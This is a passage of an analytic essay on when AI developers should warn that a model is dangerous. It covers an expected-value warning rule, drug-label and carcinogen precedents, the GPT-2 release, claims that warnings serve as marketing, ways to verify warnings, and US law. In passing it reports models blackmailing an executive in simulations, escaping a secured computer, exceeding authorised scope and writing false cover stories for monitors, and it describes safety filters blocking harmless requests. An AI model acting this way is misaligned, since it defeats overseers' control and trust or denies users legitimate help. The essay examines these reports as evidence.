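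Her main examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers demand a very large difference between exposed and unexposed animals, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. If they accept a smaller difference, the reverse happens. To reduce both errors at once, they would need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

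AI developers also make such choices. Models sometimes refuse to answer test questions about biology, and a model that refuses may or may not know the answer. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. This will overstate the ability of some models, but it prevents refusal training from hiding a dangerous skill. On one test GPT-5.2 refused, or gave a deliberately limited answer, 30 per cent of the time, so the choice can matter a good deal.

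Douglas limits the role of values. How bad an error would be can change how much evidence we should demand, but it isn't itself evidence. A pandemic would be terrible, but that doesn't make it more likely that a model could help somebody start one. A developer who forgets this may slide from "this would be a disaster if it were true" to "this is probably true". Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat the heavy burden of regulation as a reason to think that a model is harmless.

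### A rule for when to warn

The argument also says roughly how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. Call the cost of a false warning F, and the loss that a true warning averts B. Compared with staying silent, the results of warning are:

| | The model is dangerous (probability p) | The model is not dangerous (probability 1 − p) |
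|---|---|---|
| Warn | Gain B | Lose F |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

The expected gain from warning is p × B − (1 − p) × F. The developer should warn if this is more than zero:

p × B > (1 − p) × F

p × B + p × F > F

p > F/(F + B)

If F is 1 and B is 49, the bar is 1/50, or 2 per cent. A developer should then warn even if it is 95 per cent sure the model is harmless.

B is the loss that the warning averts, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. If nobody can act on a warning, B is close to zero and the probability of danger needed to justify the warning is close to 100 per cent, however much harm the model could do. The formula has no term for general capability, which affects the decision only if it changes the probability of danger, B or the loss a false warning would cause.

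The same rule applies to stronger measures, but their costs are higher. With invented numbers in millions of dollars:

| Measure | Cost if the model is harmless | Loss averted if it is dangerous | Extra cost over the row above | Extra loss averted | Bar for taking this further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | 1 | 49 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Withhold the model | 10 | 85 | 9 | 36 | 20% |
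| Ask for a law that restricts all such models | 40 | 115 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

Each step requires more evidence than the last because it imposes a greater burden and prevents less additional harm. A safeguard may annoy some users, withholding the model deprives everyone of it, and a law also restricts other companies' customers. The law prevents more harm in total than withholding one model because it also covers other developers' models.

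An argument for a strict measure, such as a ban, has to compare it with the next milder measure and not only with doing nothing. At a probability of 15 per cent, withholding the model has an expected gain of 4.25 million dollars over doing nothing. But adding a safeguard has an expected gain of 6.5 million, so the developer should do that instead.

Nobody has good figures for F and B in real cases. If B in the first example were actually 4.9 rather than the estimated 49, the bar would be 17 per cent. The rule is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of danger can still disagree about whether to warn. If they disagree because of how much harm they think a false alarm would do, further tests of the model won't settle the matter.

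A worse problem is that a large enough B pushes the bar almost to zero. Someone who says that a model might kill everyone could then demand action on a one-in-a-billion chance. One reply is that probabilities this small are usually guesses, and you can often tell an equally flimsy story in which the action makes a disaster more likely. For example, if the model might help researchers prevent a pandemic, withholding it could also lead to deaths. Before relying on a huge B, the developer should have some evidence that favours one story over the other, such as a test that earlier models failed and the new one passes.

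### Drug labels, carcinogens and the EU AI Act

Drug regulators have dealt with similar questions for decades. US regulations require a drug's maker to add a warning to its label as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a serious hazard, even if nobody has definitely established that the drug is the cause. To list a side effect in a less prominent section of the label, the maker needs only "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it. To sell the drug, the maker must have substantial evidence that it works, normally from controlled trials. US law requires much more evidence that a drug helps than that it harms, and somewhat more evidence for a more prominent warning.

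This standard is far lower than proof but higher than "cannot rule out". A drug maker can't rule out most diseases in a medical dictionary as side effects of a new drug, and a label that listed them all would be useless. By analogy, GPT-5.3-Codex's results might count as reasonable evidence, since the model had passed tests of the relevant skills. A statement that a developer had not yet tested a model would not count as reasonable evidence.

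The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies things by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, the group with the strongest evidence. In 2015, IARC cited estimates of about a million cancer deaths a year from tobacco and about 34,000 from diets high in processed meat. Processed meat is much less dangerous than tobacco, but that doesn't make it a mistake to put them in the same group.

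IARC's lower groups offer a way to grade "cannot rule out" claims. Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", generally requires some positive evidence, though it may be limited. Group 3, "not classifiable", covers cases where the evidence doesn't allow a judgement, and IARC says this classification doesn't mean something is safe. A developer who can't rule out a danger because the model has passed a series of relevant tests is making something like a 2B claim. If the reason is that nobody has looked, the developer is making a Group 3 claim, and calling it a warning would be misleading.

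The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the critics' assumption that danger requires power. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

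But the Act reverses the critics' burden of proof. Extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, apply before anyone has proved that the model is powerful, let alone dangerous. A developer who thinks its model is an exception has to make the case. That is reasonable for duties whose main purpose is to find out more. It would be harder to justify for a ban, because computing power is a very rough guide to what a model can do and an even rougher guide to what harm would follow. Like any screen for general capability, the compute threshold can also miss a small specialised model.

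### Problems with cautious warnings

A "cannot rule out" claim is hard to refute, because a company that says it can't exclude a danger isn't proved wrong if nothing happens. But outsiders can check parts of the claim by asking which tests the model passed, whether earlier models failed them, and what result would have led the company to say the opposite. Anthropic said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI replaced its provisional claim about Astra with a definite one after 25 days.

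The biological ratings have been less satisfactory. OpenAI repeated its wording about ChatGPT agent almost exactly for GPT-5, and in February 2026 it was still treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. It is reasonable to carry a precaution over to newer models because they are generally at least as capable. But if a company never names a test that could settle the question, its provisional rating is permanent in practice.

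A developer can make its warnings easier to check by attaching probabilities. Nobody can show that a single estimate of 10 per cent was wrong, but a long record of such estimates can be tested. If a company gave 44 independent warnings at 10 per cent and its estimates were right, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that none came true. Developers issue too few warnings for this test to work soon, and somebody would have to find out whether each model had the capability.

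Another objection is that false alarms reduce trust. If every developer warned at exactly the 2 per cent bar, 49 warnings in 50 would be false, and people might well stop listening. The rule can account for this because F includes lost trust. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm and also destroys 5 per cent of the value of future warnings, which would otherwise avert an expected loss of 100 units. Then F is 6 instead of 1, and the bar rises from 2 to 11 per cent. The 5 per cent is a guess, but the example shows that a moderate loss of trust could matter more than all the other harm from a false warning.

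The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates US drug labels, has similarly worried that if labels list theoretical hazards, readers will pay less attention to important ones. The best remedy is for the warning to include how likely the danger is. People would call a forecaster a liar if she said it would rain and it stayed dry, but usually not if she had given a 20 per cent chance. A developer that says it has no definitive evidence protects some of its credibility, provided its chief executive doesn't publicly claim the opposite.

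Restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computers. Anthropic admitted that its filters for Opus 4 might block some harmless questions. A commenter on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* had asked Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The chat shut down mid-sentence, and the commenter suspected that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered a biology filter.

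Even an accurate filter will block mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 10 in 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 9 of them but also blocks 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,100 for each harmful one it catches. This may still be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to an epidemic and the harmless ones are mostly about science fiction. It is harder to defend if many of the blocked users are hospital staff trying to repair their systems.

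A developer can reduce F without giving up much of B by making safeguards narrower. Anthropic, for example, aimed its filters at long sequences of help with making weapons and did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Similarly, OpenAI planned to give selected defenders wider access to Astra's cybersecurity skills. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. That praise is easier to accept for a safeguard on one kind of request than for withholding the whole model.

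### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI published a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model and its training data. This is the best-known early case of a company holding back a language model as a precaution. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often coherently, and The Verge reported at the time that OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news articles and to automate spam and abuse. OpenAI and outside experts agreed that GPT-2 was not a breakthrough, so OpenAI was warning of danger without claiming that the model was especially powerful.

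Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS". She objected that it put academics at a disadvantage, since few could afford to rebuild the model, while a government that wanted to spread propaganda could easily afford to. In terms of the rule, she thought F was larger and B smaller than OpenAI had assumed.

Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, disputed the link between the model's skill and the harm. He said that people who spread false news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely limits them. Spam filters look at signals such as the sender's internet address as well as the text. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time "proving it was actually dangerous".

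Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had consulted outside experts and wanted to err on the side of caution. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between the risks of GPT-2 and those of the more advanced systems that would follow. He pointed out that releasing the full model would be "irreversible".

If a release can't be undone, that is a good reason to delay it, but only if the developer will learn something during the delay. Suppose a delay does 2 units of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 40. If the developer will know by the end of the delay whether the model is dangerous, it should wait whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent (2 ÷ 40). If the developer will learn nothing, or if a determined group can build the same model in the meantime, the delay may do 2 units of harm and bring very little benefit.

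OpenAI released larger versions in stages, followed by the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Mint observed in 2026 that far more powerful models had appeared since "without unleashing Armageddon". But OpenAI had warned about spam and false news, not catastrophe. Small increases in either would be hard to detect, so the uneventful release is fairly good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. It is even weaker evidence about the later systems that Brundage had in mind.

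A developer can be right to warn about a model that has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though such warnings will prove false 98 per cent of the time. But anyone whose warning proves false can make this excuse, so it is fairer to judge a warning by the evidence the developer had at the time. The weakness in OpenAI's case, which Rao identified, was that it had shown GPT-2 could write plausible text but not that a shortage of such text was holding propagandists back. More evidence of general capability would not have shown this.

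Under the rule, OpenAI had adequate grounds for a public caution, which would have done little harm. The case for withholding the model for almost nine months was much weaker, because the delay hindered researchers and probably prevented little harm. The episode still affected trust seven years later, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Mint began its article by recalling GPT-2 and noted that Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's research director at the time. It still concluded that "This time, he might be right", so he had lost some credibility over the earlier alarm, but not all of it.

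### Evidence before regulation

A warning should need the most evidence when someone uses it to argue for a law. In an article on evidence-based AI policy, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

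There is a good case for this view. A law binds companies and users that had no part in the warning, and it may be hard to repeal. If the feared capability turns out to be harmless, the public may lose useful products for years without noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can give a meaningful probability for disasters caused by very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. If they are right, p in the formula is little more than a guess.

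Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting too high a bar for evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers depend on money from the industry they study.

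A record without accidents can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would have a 5 per cent chance of completing all nine.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair reminder to ask who benefits from delay. They report that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry affiliations that the article did not originally disclose. But by the mid-1960s the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. Evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties is much weaker, so someone can ask for more of it in good faith. Developers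 can gain from exaggerating a danger as well as from denying one.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register advanced models, assess their risks and report serious incidents.

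The F/(F+B) rule supports this distinction. A requirement to register a model might cause a loss of 1 if the model is harmless and prevent a loss of 9 if it is dangerous, mostly because officials would learn about the danger sooner. The bar would be 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the restrictive law in the earlier example. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, so the two groups may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

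They could still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of wrongly requiring some companies to register "practically negligible", since it amounts to some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but an independent assessment of an advanced model takes expert staff, access to the model and time. Casper and colleagues also concede that process rules can lead to stricter ones, but reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which people who want evidence-based policy should hope for. The same information could also persuade policymakers that a warning was false.

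## Judging a warning from a developer that profits from being believed

An AI developer might expect a warning about its model to increase sales, because a model that can break into a bank's network sounds as if it could also do a lot of legitimate work. Drug companies usually expect the opposite when they add a warning to a label. Outsiders rarely see all the evidence behind an AI developer's warning, so they have to decide how far to believe a company that may gain from it.

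### The marketing argument

Critics of the AI industry think its warnings also serve as advertisements, because a claim of danger suggests power, and power attracts customers and investors. Alarming warnings on bottles of very hot sauce work similarly, putting off some shoppers and attracting others.

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term *criti-hype* for a related problem in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its sellers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. Emotion AI, for example, is software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Critics who feared it would manipulate whole populations assumed that it worked. A more immediate worry was that employers would use it in hiring, where it could do harm because it didn't work.

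Vinsel's term describes critics who repeat a company's boasts, but people also apply it to the industry's own warnings. Vice's podcast page *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* says people tell you these technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) makes a company's technology seem sophisticated and encourages investment. It also gives executives influence over regulation and lets them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the less advanced ones they already sell. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that such talk lets technology leaders pose as ethical guardians. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, some critics suspected that the model wasn't ready and that the company wanted to excite investors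 before listing its shares.

The suspicion that warnings about AI are meant to increase sales is much older than Mythos Preview. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records this charge against Elon Musk, and replies that two years before anyone made it, he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The donation is some evidence that Musk was sincere, but a sincere person can still profit from a warning and may examine it less carefully as a result.

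A better objection is that the warnings may not bring in much money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether talk of existential risk causes the hype and investment that accompany it. It attributes executives' prominence in policy debates mainly to the power and resources they already had, and points out that warnings strengthen the case for regulating their companies. But the marketing argument can hold even if warnings didn't cause the whole AI boom, as long as a company expects a warning to bring in more business than it drives away.

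### Whether warnings make AI look powerful

The nearest experiments on how people react to warnings give mixed results. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, a set of three surveys with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. Reading the items raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

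This seems to support the critics, but the survey asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who gave a higher answer may have thought that AI was more capable, or only that a disaster was more likely. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might mix different things. A person can also believe that AI might destroy humanity without believing that it would be good at ordinary tasks such as accounting.

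*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether warnings make AI seem useful. In the study, 97 people read extracts from three alarming texts, one of them Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their combined answers about AI replacing human workers barely changed, and the data were about seven times more probable if the texts had no effect on those answers than if they had one. Separate questions on whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years gave no clear result. The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading.

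A warning can also make a product look slightly worse. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. The strongest label, which disclosed both the flattery and its impact, slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers. If we picked one person who saw that label and one who saw no label, the first would have given the lower rating about 54 per cent of the time. But this label warned of a flaw, and a warning about power might work differently.

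None of these experiments tests whether a company's warning about its own product makes buyers or investors value the product more, and the marketing argument depends on this claim. Researchers could test it with buyers by giving purchasing managers the same description of a model, with and without a warning from its developer, and asking what they would pay.

### How far to discount a warning

Even if the critics are right about the companies' motives, a warning can still carry some information. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is hazardous, and that developers warn about 90 per cent of hazardous models. How much a warning should change her mind depends on how often developers also warn about harmless ones:

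| Share of harmless models that draw a warning | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% | 3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

For the middle row, the starting odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A warning multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, which gives 0.375, or a probability of 27 per cent.

If warnings are profitable, developers will give more of them about harmless models, and each warning will be weaker evidence of danger. A critic is therefore right to discount the developer's word, perhaps almost to nothing, but can't conclude that the model is harmless. A warning would lower the probability of danger only if developers warned about harmless models more often than about dangerous ones. That might happen if a company hid real dangers from regulators and invented others for customers. Even then, if it warned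 about 50 per cent of its dangerous models and 60 per cent of its harmless ones, a warning would lower the probability of danger only from 20 to 17 per cent.

The discount applies to the developer's word, not to evidence that others can check. The flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox were real, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing them. The AI safety researcher Chan similarly argues in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that companies' headline claims often mislead but their specific claims about test scores are almost always correct. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent on a popular test of academic knowledge, but it had let GPT-4o reason step by step and compared it with models that had not done so. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent. Both figures were accurate, and the caption disclosed the method, but the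 announcement made GPT-4o's lead look larger than it was.

Companies can also profit from reassurance. Chan's example is OpenAI's 2024 uplift study of GPT-4. OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, and experts with GPT-4 did better at all five. It then corrected for testing five separate questions, which made the bar for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that their combined result was significant. If he is right, OpenAI understated the evidence of danger.

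Critics also have financial interests. Jensen Huang, who called the fears a distraction, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers. Several of the firms that questioned Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview sell competing security products. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute the claims of these critics.

### What makes a warning more credible

A warning is more credible if the developer also does something it would be unlikely to do for a harmless model, such as giving up revenue by withholding the model. Suppose that, among the models they warn about, developers withhold half of the hazardous ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. Withholding then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and it raises the probability that the model is hazardous from 27 per cent, as in the earlier example, to 65 per cent.

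But a developer may also withhold a large model because it lacks the chips to run it for everyone. Such a developer might withhold 60 per cent of its hazardous models and 40 per cent of its harmless ones. The ratio of the two rates then falls to 1.5, and the belief that a withheld model is hazardous rises only to 36 per cent.

This rival explanation is plausible for Mythos Preview, which was larger than its predecessors. Anthropic had some computing power to spare, since it offered Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in credits. But its annual revenue was then running at about $30 billion, so the credits were worth little more than a day's sales and don't show that it could have served the model to all its customers. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, so it had mostly delayed sales of such models rather than given them up. The restraint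 is modest evidence that Anthropic believed its warning. Anthropic could strengthen that evidence by publishing how much computing power a general release would have needed and how much the company had.

An admission that makes the company look bad is harder to explain as marketing. US courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but when the speaker is unavailable to testify, they admit one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. OpenAI's remark that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope comes close to this standard, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's report that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured computer is more ambiguous. It embarrasses a company that promises safety, but it also makes the model look skilled.

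Confirmation from an affected company is valuable because the company has little reason to flatter the developer. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's reputation when it disclosed an attack by AI agents. Maintainers can also reject a claim, as cURL's maintainers did with three of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but both benefit if people think the most advanced AI is extraordinary, so their agreement that such models are dangerous is weaker evidence than it may seem. If OpenAI said that Anthropic's model was better than its own at writing exploits, that would be much stronger evidence, because OpenAI would lose customers by saying so.

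Independent tests can do more than any of these. Suppose an outside tester detects 90 per cent of hazardous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the discounted warning left a 27 per cent probability that the model is hazardous, a positive result would raise it to 87 per cent. The developer's motives would then matter only if they affected the test, for example by influencing which version it submitted.

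### The staff warnings of November 2026

The marketing argument fits less well with the staff warnings, which Mills reported on 24 November 2026, that the newest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI are too unsafe to release. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, and people trying to promote a product would be unlikely to ask for that.

Mills describes her sources, who number more than two dozen, as familiar with the internal debates. Some of the people she spoke to were outside the companies, so the number of sources is not a count of worried employees. It also does not show how common the worry is. If the two companies had 5,000 staff between them and only 1 per cent were this alarmed, there would still be 50 people for a reporter to interview.

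Two dozen sources may also provide fewer than two dozen independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each warning, taken alone, multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Twenty-five independent warnings would multiply them by about 25,000 (1.5²⁵). If all 25 sources had heard about the same two internal tests, the right figure might be nearer 2.25 (1.5²).

Some of what the sources say is open to checking, but much of it is not:

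| Claim | What outsiders can check | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems | High ability in mathematics |
| Unreleased models have caused serious incidents | The breach of Hugging Face, which both companies involved have confirmed | That such models can do real damage |
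| The newest models are difficult or impossible to contain in tests | Nothing in the article, which gives no test results | How likely the models are to escape control |
| The newest models hide their reasoning or write false "cover stories" for monitors | Nothing in the article, which gives no transcripts or rates | Whether people can trust a common method of supervision |

The claims most relevant to safety are the hardest to check. It would help to know how many tests the companies ran, how often a model hid its reasoning, and whether newer models did so more often than older ones. Some of the alarm is about future models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them, but Mills notes that the internal models had yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

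Anonymity protects the sources from retaliation, but then nobody can question them or hold them accountable for mistakes. Since 2026, California law has protected certain safety staff at AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not to journalists. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Testimony under oath would be better evidence than an anonymous interview, because lawmakers could ask what each person had seen and lying would be a crime.

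In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed the main claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. These replies are compatible with the warnings but don't confirm them, and they make the companies look responsible. IBTimes UK points out that the article includes no response from executives to the allegation that they might put profit before safety.

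In premarket trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time. We have no evidence that the article caused the fall, but we would not expect a fall if warnings reliably excited investors.

The article's sources may have interests of their own, since employees of AI companies often own shares. They could gain if people think their models are powerful and lose if regulators halt development. The article includes a proposal that companies keep their most advanced models internal and sell products based on them, which would also suit the companies commercially. A reader can take the staff's fears seriously and still question whether they justify this proposal, especially since Anthropic itself says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

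The article is good evidence that some well-informed people are alarmed. It is weaker evidence that the models are as dangerous as those people fear, and it gives almost no basis for estimating how much harm the models might do.

### Showing danger without spreading it

A developer may be unable to publish its best evidence because the evidence is itself dangerous. It still has several ways to convince outsiders.

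A developer can let a government institute test its model in confidence. The institute's staff see any exploits or weapons advice the model produces, while the public sees only the conclusion. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview worked roughly like this. The public must trust the institute, but the institute doesn't profit from sales of the model.

If such testing is voluntary, the developer still decides which model to submit, when, and for how long. For instance, AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other researchers also can't repeat a confidential test to find mistakes. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing its methods, the number of attempts and the results for older models, none of which would help an attacker much.

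A developer can make a cryptographic commitment to a specific finding, such as a software flaw, by publishing a hash of a file that describes it. Anthropic did this for flaws that nobody had yet repaired. The developer should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, an attacker who suspected that a short file named a faulty part of a program could compute the hash for each part until one matched.

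Even after the developer publishes the file, the hash doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help. A developer could also publish 1,000 hashes and reveal only the 50 files that turned out to describe real flaws. To prevent this, it should promise in advance to reveal every file by a fixed date.

Commitments also don't suit every danger. A developer can safely publish a software flaw once it has been repaired, but a recipe for a nerve agent never becomes safe to publish. The developer could instead show the file only to an official examiner, who would check it against the public hash. A tendency to misbehave is also hard to commit to, because a few transcripts don't show how often the model behaves that way.

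A third option is for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that developers, or evaluators they hire to test finished products, do most of the safety verification. Developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. An embedded evaluator could watch training, read incident reports and see results that the company would prefer not to publish. An evaluator who had been present could say whether the claims in Mills's article were true, without revealing how the models work.

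Someone who works alongside a company's staff for years may start to see things their way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at one nuclear power plant. An evaluator whom the developer pays, or can dismiss, has a further reason to be agreeable. Confidentiality agreements could stop the evaluator from contradicting a misleading announcement, so the contract should guarantee the right to contradict it at least in general terms.

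Evaluators also depend on records the company's staff keep. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally following procedures. Aviation rules make such overlooking harder by requiring developers to document software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it.

### What the law requires of each claim

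US law treats exaggerated claims of ability and exaggerated claims of danger somewhat differently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. If an advertisement refers to tests, the advertiser must have tests that show what the advertisement says. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors including the kind of claim, the harm a false claim would do, and what experts consider reasonable. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency alleged that independent tests had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text.

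A developer that tells customers its model can write working exploits clearly needs evidence that it can. A warning that the model is too dangerous to release is harder to classify. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers took the warning as a claim about the product, that it was likely to mislead them, and that it mattered to their decisions. According to the marketing argument, customers do take warnings as product claims, but the experiments so far don't establish this.

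California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. The rule covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a cautious warning that turns out to be wrong is still lawful if the developer believed it and had reasonable grounds for it.

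SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must have one of a few causes, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's control, and a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A warning that human criminals could use a model to write exploits may fall outside this definition. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning about that much every 18 minutes when it announced Mythos Preview.

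The statute also lets a developer remove details from the documents it must publish if that is necessary to protect, for example, public safety or cybersecurity. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An official could then check an old warning against the evidence the developer had at the time.

Rule 10b-5, a securities rule that protects investors, forbids anyone buying or selling securities, or speaking in connection with such trades, to misstate an important fact or omit one whose absence makes other statements misleading. It applies to Anthropic's listed shares and to shares that a private company sells to investors. The speaker must have meant to deceive or been reckless, so an honest mistake is not fraud under this rule. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of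 an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, much as risk does.

Under this rule, a developer could be liable for inventing a danger to make its technology seem valuable, or for describing a security failure as merely possible when it had already happened. Predictions get more protection. A listed company is usually not liable for an incorrect forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful cautions, although this protection does not cover an initial public offering. An honest opinion isn't false just because it is mistaken, but it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, "We believe this model is too dangerous to release" could be misleading if the company had run no relevant tests and investors would reasonably assume that it had.

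An empty warning can also add to a developer's legal risk if somebody later gets hurt. Kierans and colleagues explain that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was common. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that has publicly called its model dangerous would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and a court might ask why it had not taken cheap precautions. This risk gives a company some reason not to invent dangers and makes a specific, signed warning somewhat more believable than a vague one.
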